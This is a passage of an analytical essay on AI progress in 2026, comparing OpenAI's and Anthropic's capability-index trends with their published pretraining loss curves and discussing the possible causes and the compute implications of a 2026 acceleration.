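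Epoch AI's scores up to the summer of 2026 fit this fairly well.

| Developer | Models compared | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

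OpenAI's pace rose once and then held, while Anthropic's rose only after September 2025. But the pattern depends on which models one compares. Between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive versions, the pace was 21 points a year. With the autumn releases, OpenAI's pace may have risen a second time rather than held. Epoch AI found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2, so OpenAI gained about 13 points in the four months after GPT-5.6 Sol, more than in the eleven months before it.

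The timing at Anthropic also fits poorly with nostalgebraist's account. The ten-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet owed little to pretraining and was complete by February 2025, eight months before the break. nostalgebraist could answer that Anthropic only later made large-scale use of methods other than pretraining, and the public data can't settle whether that is true.

METR partly agrees with the objection. According to Lorica, METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the line became steeper. The case for a feedback loop therefore depends mainly on progress during 2026. If the line became steeper because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale, the boost should fade once the two use similar amounts of compute.

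### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss is a record that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives approximate losses for four later models, along with their scores on Anthropic's index. The third column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next token.

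| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting code but only third on the index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. Loss started falling again with GPT-5.3.

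Cotra, Denain and their co-author fitted two straight lines to 13 models and date the start of the sevenfold acceleration to February 2026. On their trend line, loss had fallen by about 0.12 by November, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Other fits give an acceleration of about fourfold to tenfold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

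One explanation, proposed by gw, is that the company has been working through a backlog of pretraining research. gw cites its president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, enough time for at least one more large training run. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects the company catching up, and the curve should flatten once the backlog is gone.

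Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI measured loss on code and recent models train on more code than older ones did. Recent models could therefore improve on this sample without improving as much on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. Sample size probably affects the level of the curve more than its slope, because every model predicts the same text.

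Another possible artefact comes from a change in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole file equally well has an 11% higher loss per token, so 0.90 becomes 1.00. An uncorrected change in 2024 could have hidden real progress and made the early slope too flat. It couldn't have caused the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

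### Why the index has no matching break

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, which Kinniment and colleagues set out in November, changes slope at the same time as OpenAI's loss. A rough calculation shows the size of the discrepancy. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and Anthropic's index rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.12 would correspond to a rise of about 40 points. OpenAI's best ECI score has risen by only about 20 since GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and some of that must have come from better reinforcement learning. A rate based on one pair of models is unreliable, but the gap between 40 and 20 points is wide.

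In a research note of 5 December 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as written reasoning. According to Techkoll's summary of the note, improvement in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so they measure this skill and prediction together. OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 improved mostly in their use of output, and those of 2026 improved more in prediction. The two abilities combined could have risen at a steady rate throughout.

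This fits the table of losses, where o1 and o3 gained 15 and 22 points over GPT-4o at almost the same loss. But it requires a coincidence, because gains from reasoning would have had to slow just as pretraining sped up. OpenAI may have moved staff and chips from reasoning to pretraining, which could explain the timing. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and says its notes get less review than its reports.

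Scores may also be lagging behind improvements in loss, because a new base model needs months of reinforcement learning to reach its potential. OpenAI's 13-point gain between July and November fits this explanation. A few more releases would show whether the gains continue.

### Anthropic's curve and progress at a fixed loss

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve, which goes back to the first Claude model in 2023. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes but not the levels. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change at OpenAI may look clearer partly because its loss was nearly flat in the earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. If so, the backlog at OpenAI explains much of what is unusual about its curve.

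Anthropic's chart ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has both a markedly lower loss than its predecessors and a score well above Claude Fable 5.2's on Anthropic's index.

Kaplan objects to using loss as the measure of progress mainly because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. He writes that loss is still useful in research, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is also easy to distort. Ivanov, a researcher who works with open models, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity, which is calculated from loss, would be infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

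Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much capability rises when loss stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the base model behind each. He then fitted

ECI = constant + b × loss + c × release date

where *c* is the yearly gain at a fixed loss. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

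Loss and release date tend to be correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ivanov's models make this easier because they range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, so models from the same month can have very different losses. The fit explains 90% of the variation in scores. He used only text from after the models' training data ended, and got nearly the same result with web text, code and other material. This counts against Ord's worry about code, although he didn't test OpenAI's models or its sample.

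The 52% only approximates the share of progress that comes from reinforcement learning. The date term includes everything that improves over time without lowering loss, such as practice on tasks like those in benchmarks and training on stronger models' answers. The comparison also divides the average gain of all 19 models by the gain of the best ones. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models. If it does, half of the recent rise in the ECI would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss.

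For comparison, Ivanov cites an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year for the best models overall, up from 14 in Epoch's earlier analysis. The new releases are therefore already making the fitted line steeper.

### From time to compute

All these charts have time on the horizontal axis, so they can't separate the returns to compute from the effect of better methods. The uncertainty is large even for OpenAI's loss, which is measured precisely.

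OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 from roughly 0.9 in the nine months after February. We can estimate how much effective compute this took by assuming that reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.178, as in the refitted Chinchilla formula. The estimates are only illustrations, because that formula came from different text and older models. They also depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody outside the company knows for this code.

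| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss before and after | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 to 0.38 | 5-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.30 to 0.18 | 18-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.20 to 0.08 | 170-fold |

If compute quadruples and methods become three times as efficient every year, effective compute grows about 6-fold in nine months. At that rate, the progress of 2026 was ordinary if the floor is 0.4, and the flat years before it were the exception, but the same progress was remarkable if the floor is 0.7. The chart looks the same with either floor.

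Raschka asked for a version of the chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would show whether OpenAI's 2026 models used far more compute than their predecessors, which would largely test gw's account. But it still wouldn't show how much of any improvement came from compute, because the newer models also use newer methods.

To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, researchers would need several models trained by one method with different amounts of compute, like those of Hoffmann's team. The bend in the curve of results against compute would also give an estimate of the floor. A second series trained with an older method would show how much compute the newer method saves and whether the saving grows with scale. METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures during its assessment, but the public version leaves out too much for readers to draw the curve themselves.

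Curves of this kind would still cover only pretraining. o1 and o3 gained their points at nearly constant loss, so no chart of loss would show the returns to their training. A developer would also have to publish index scores against the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering, with the base model held fixed.
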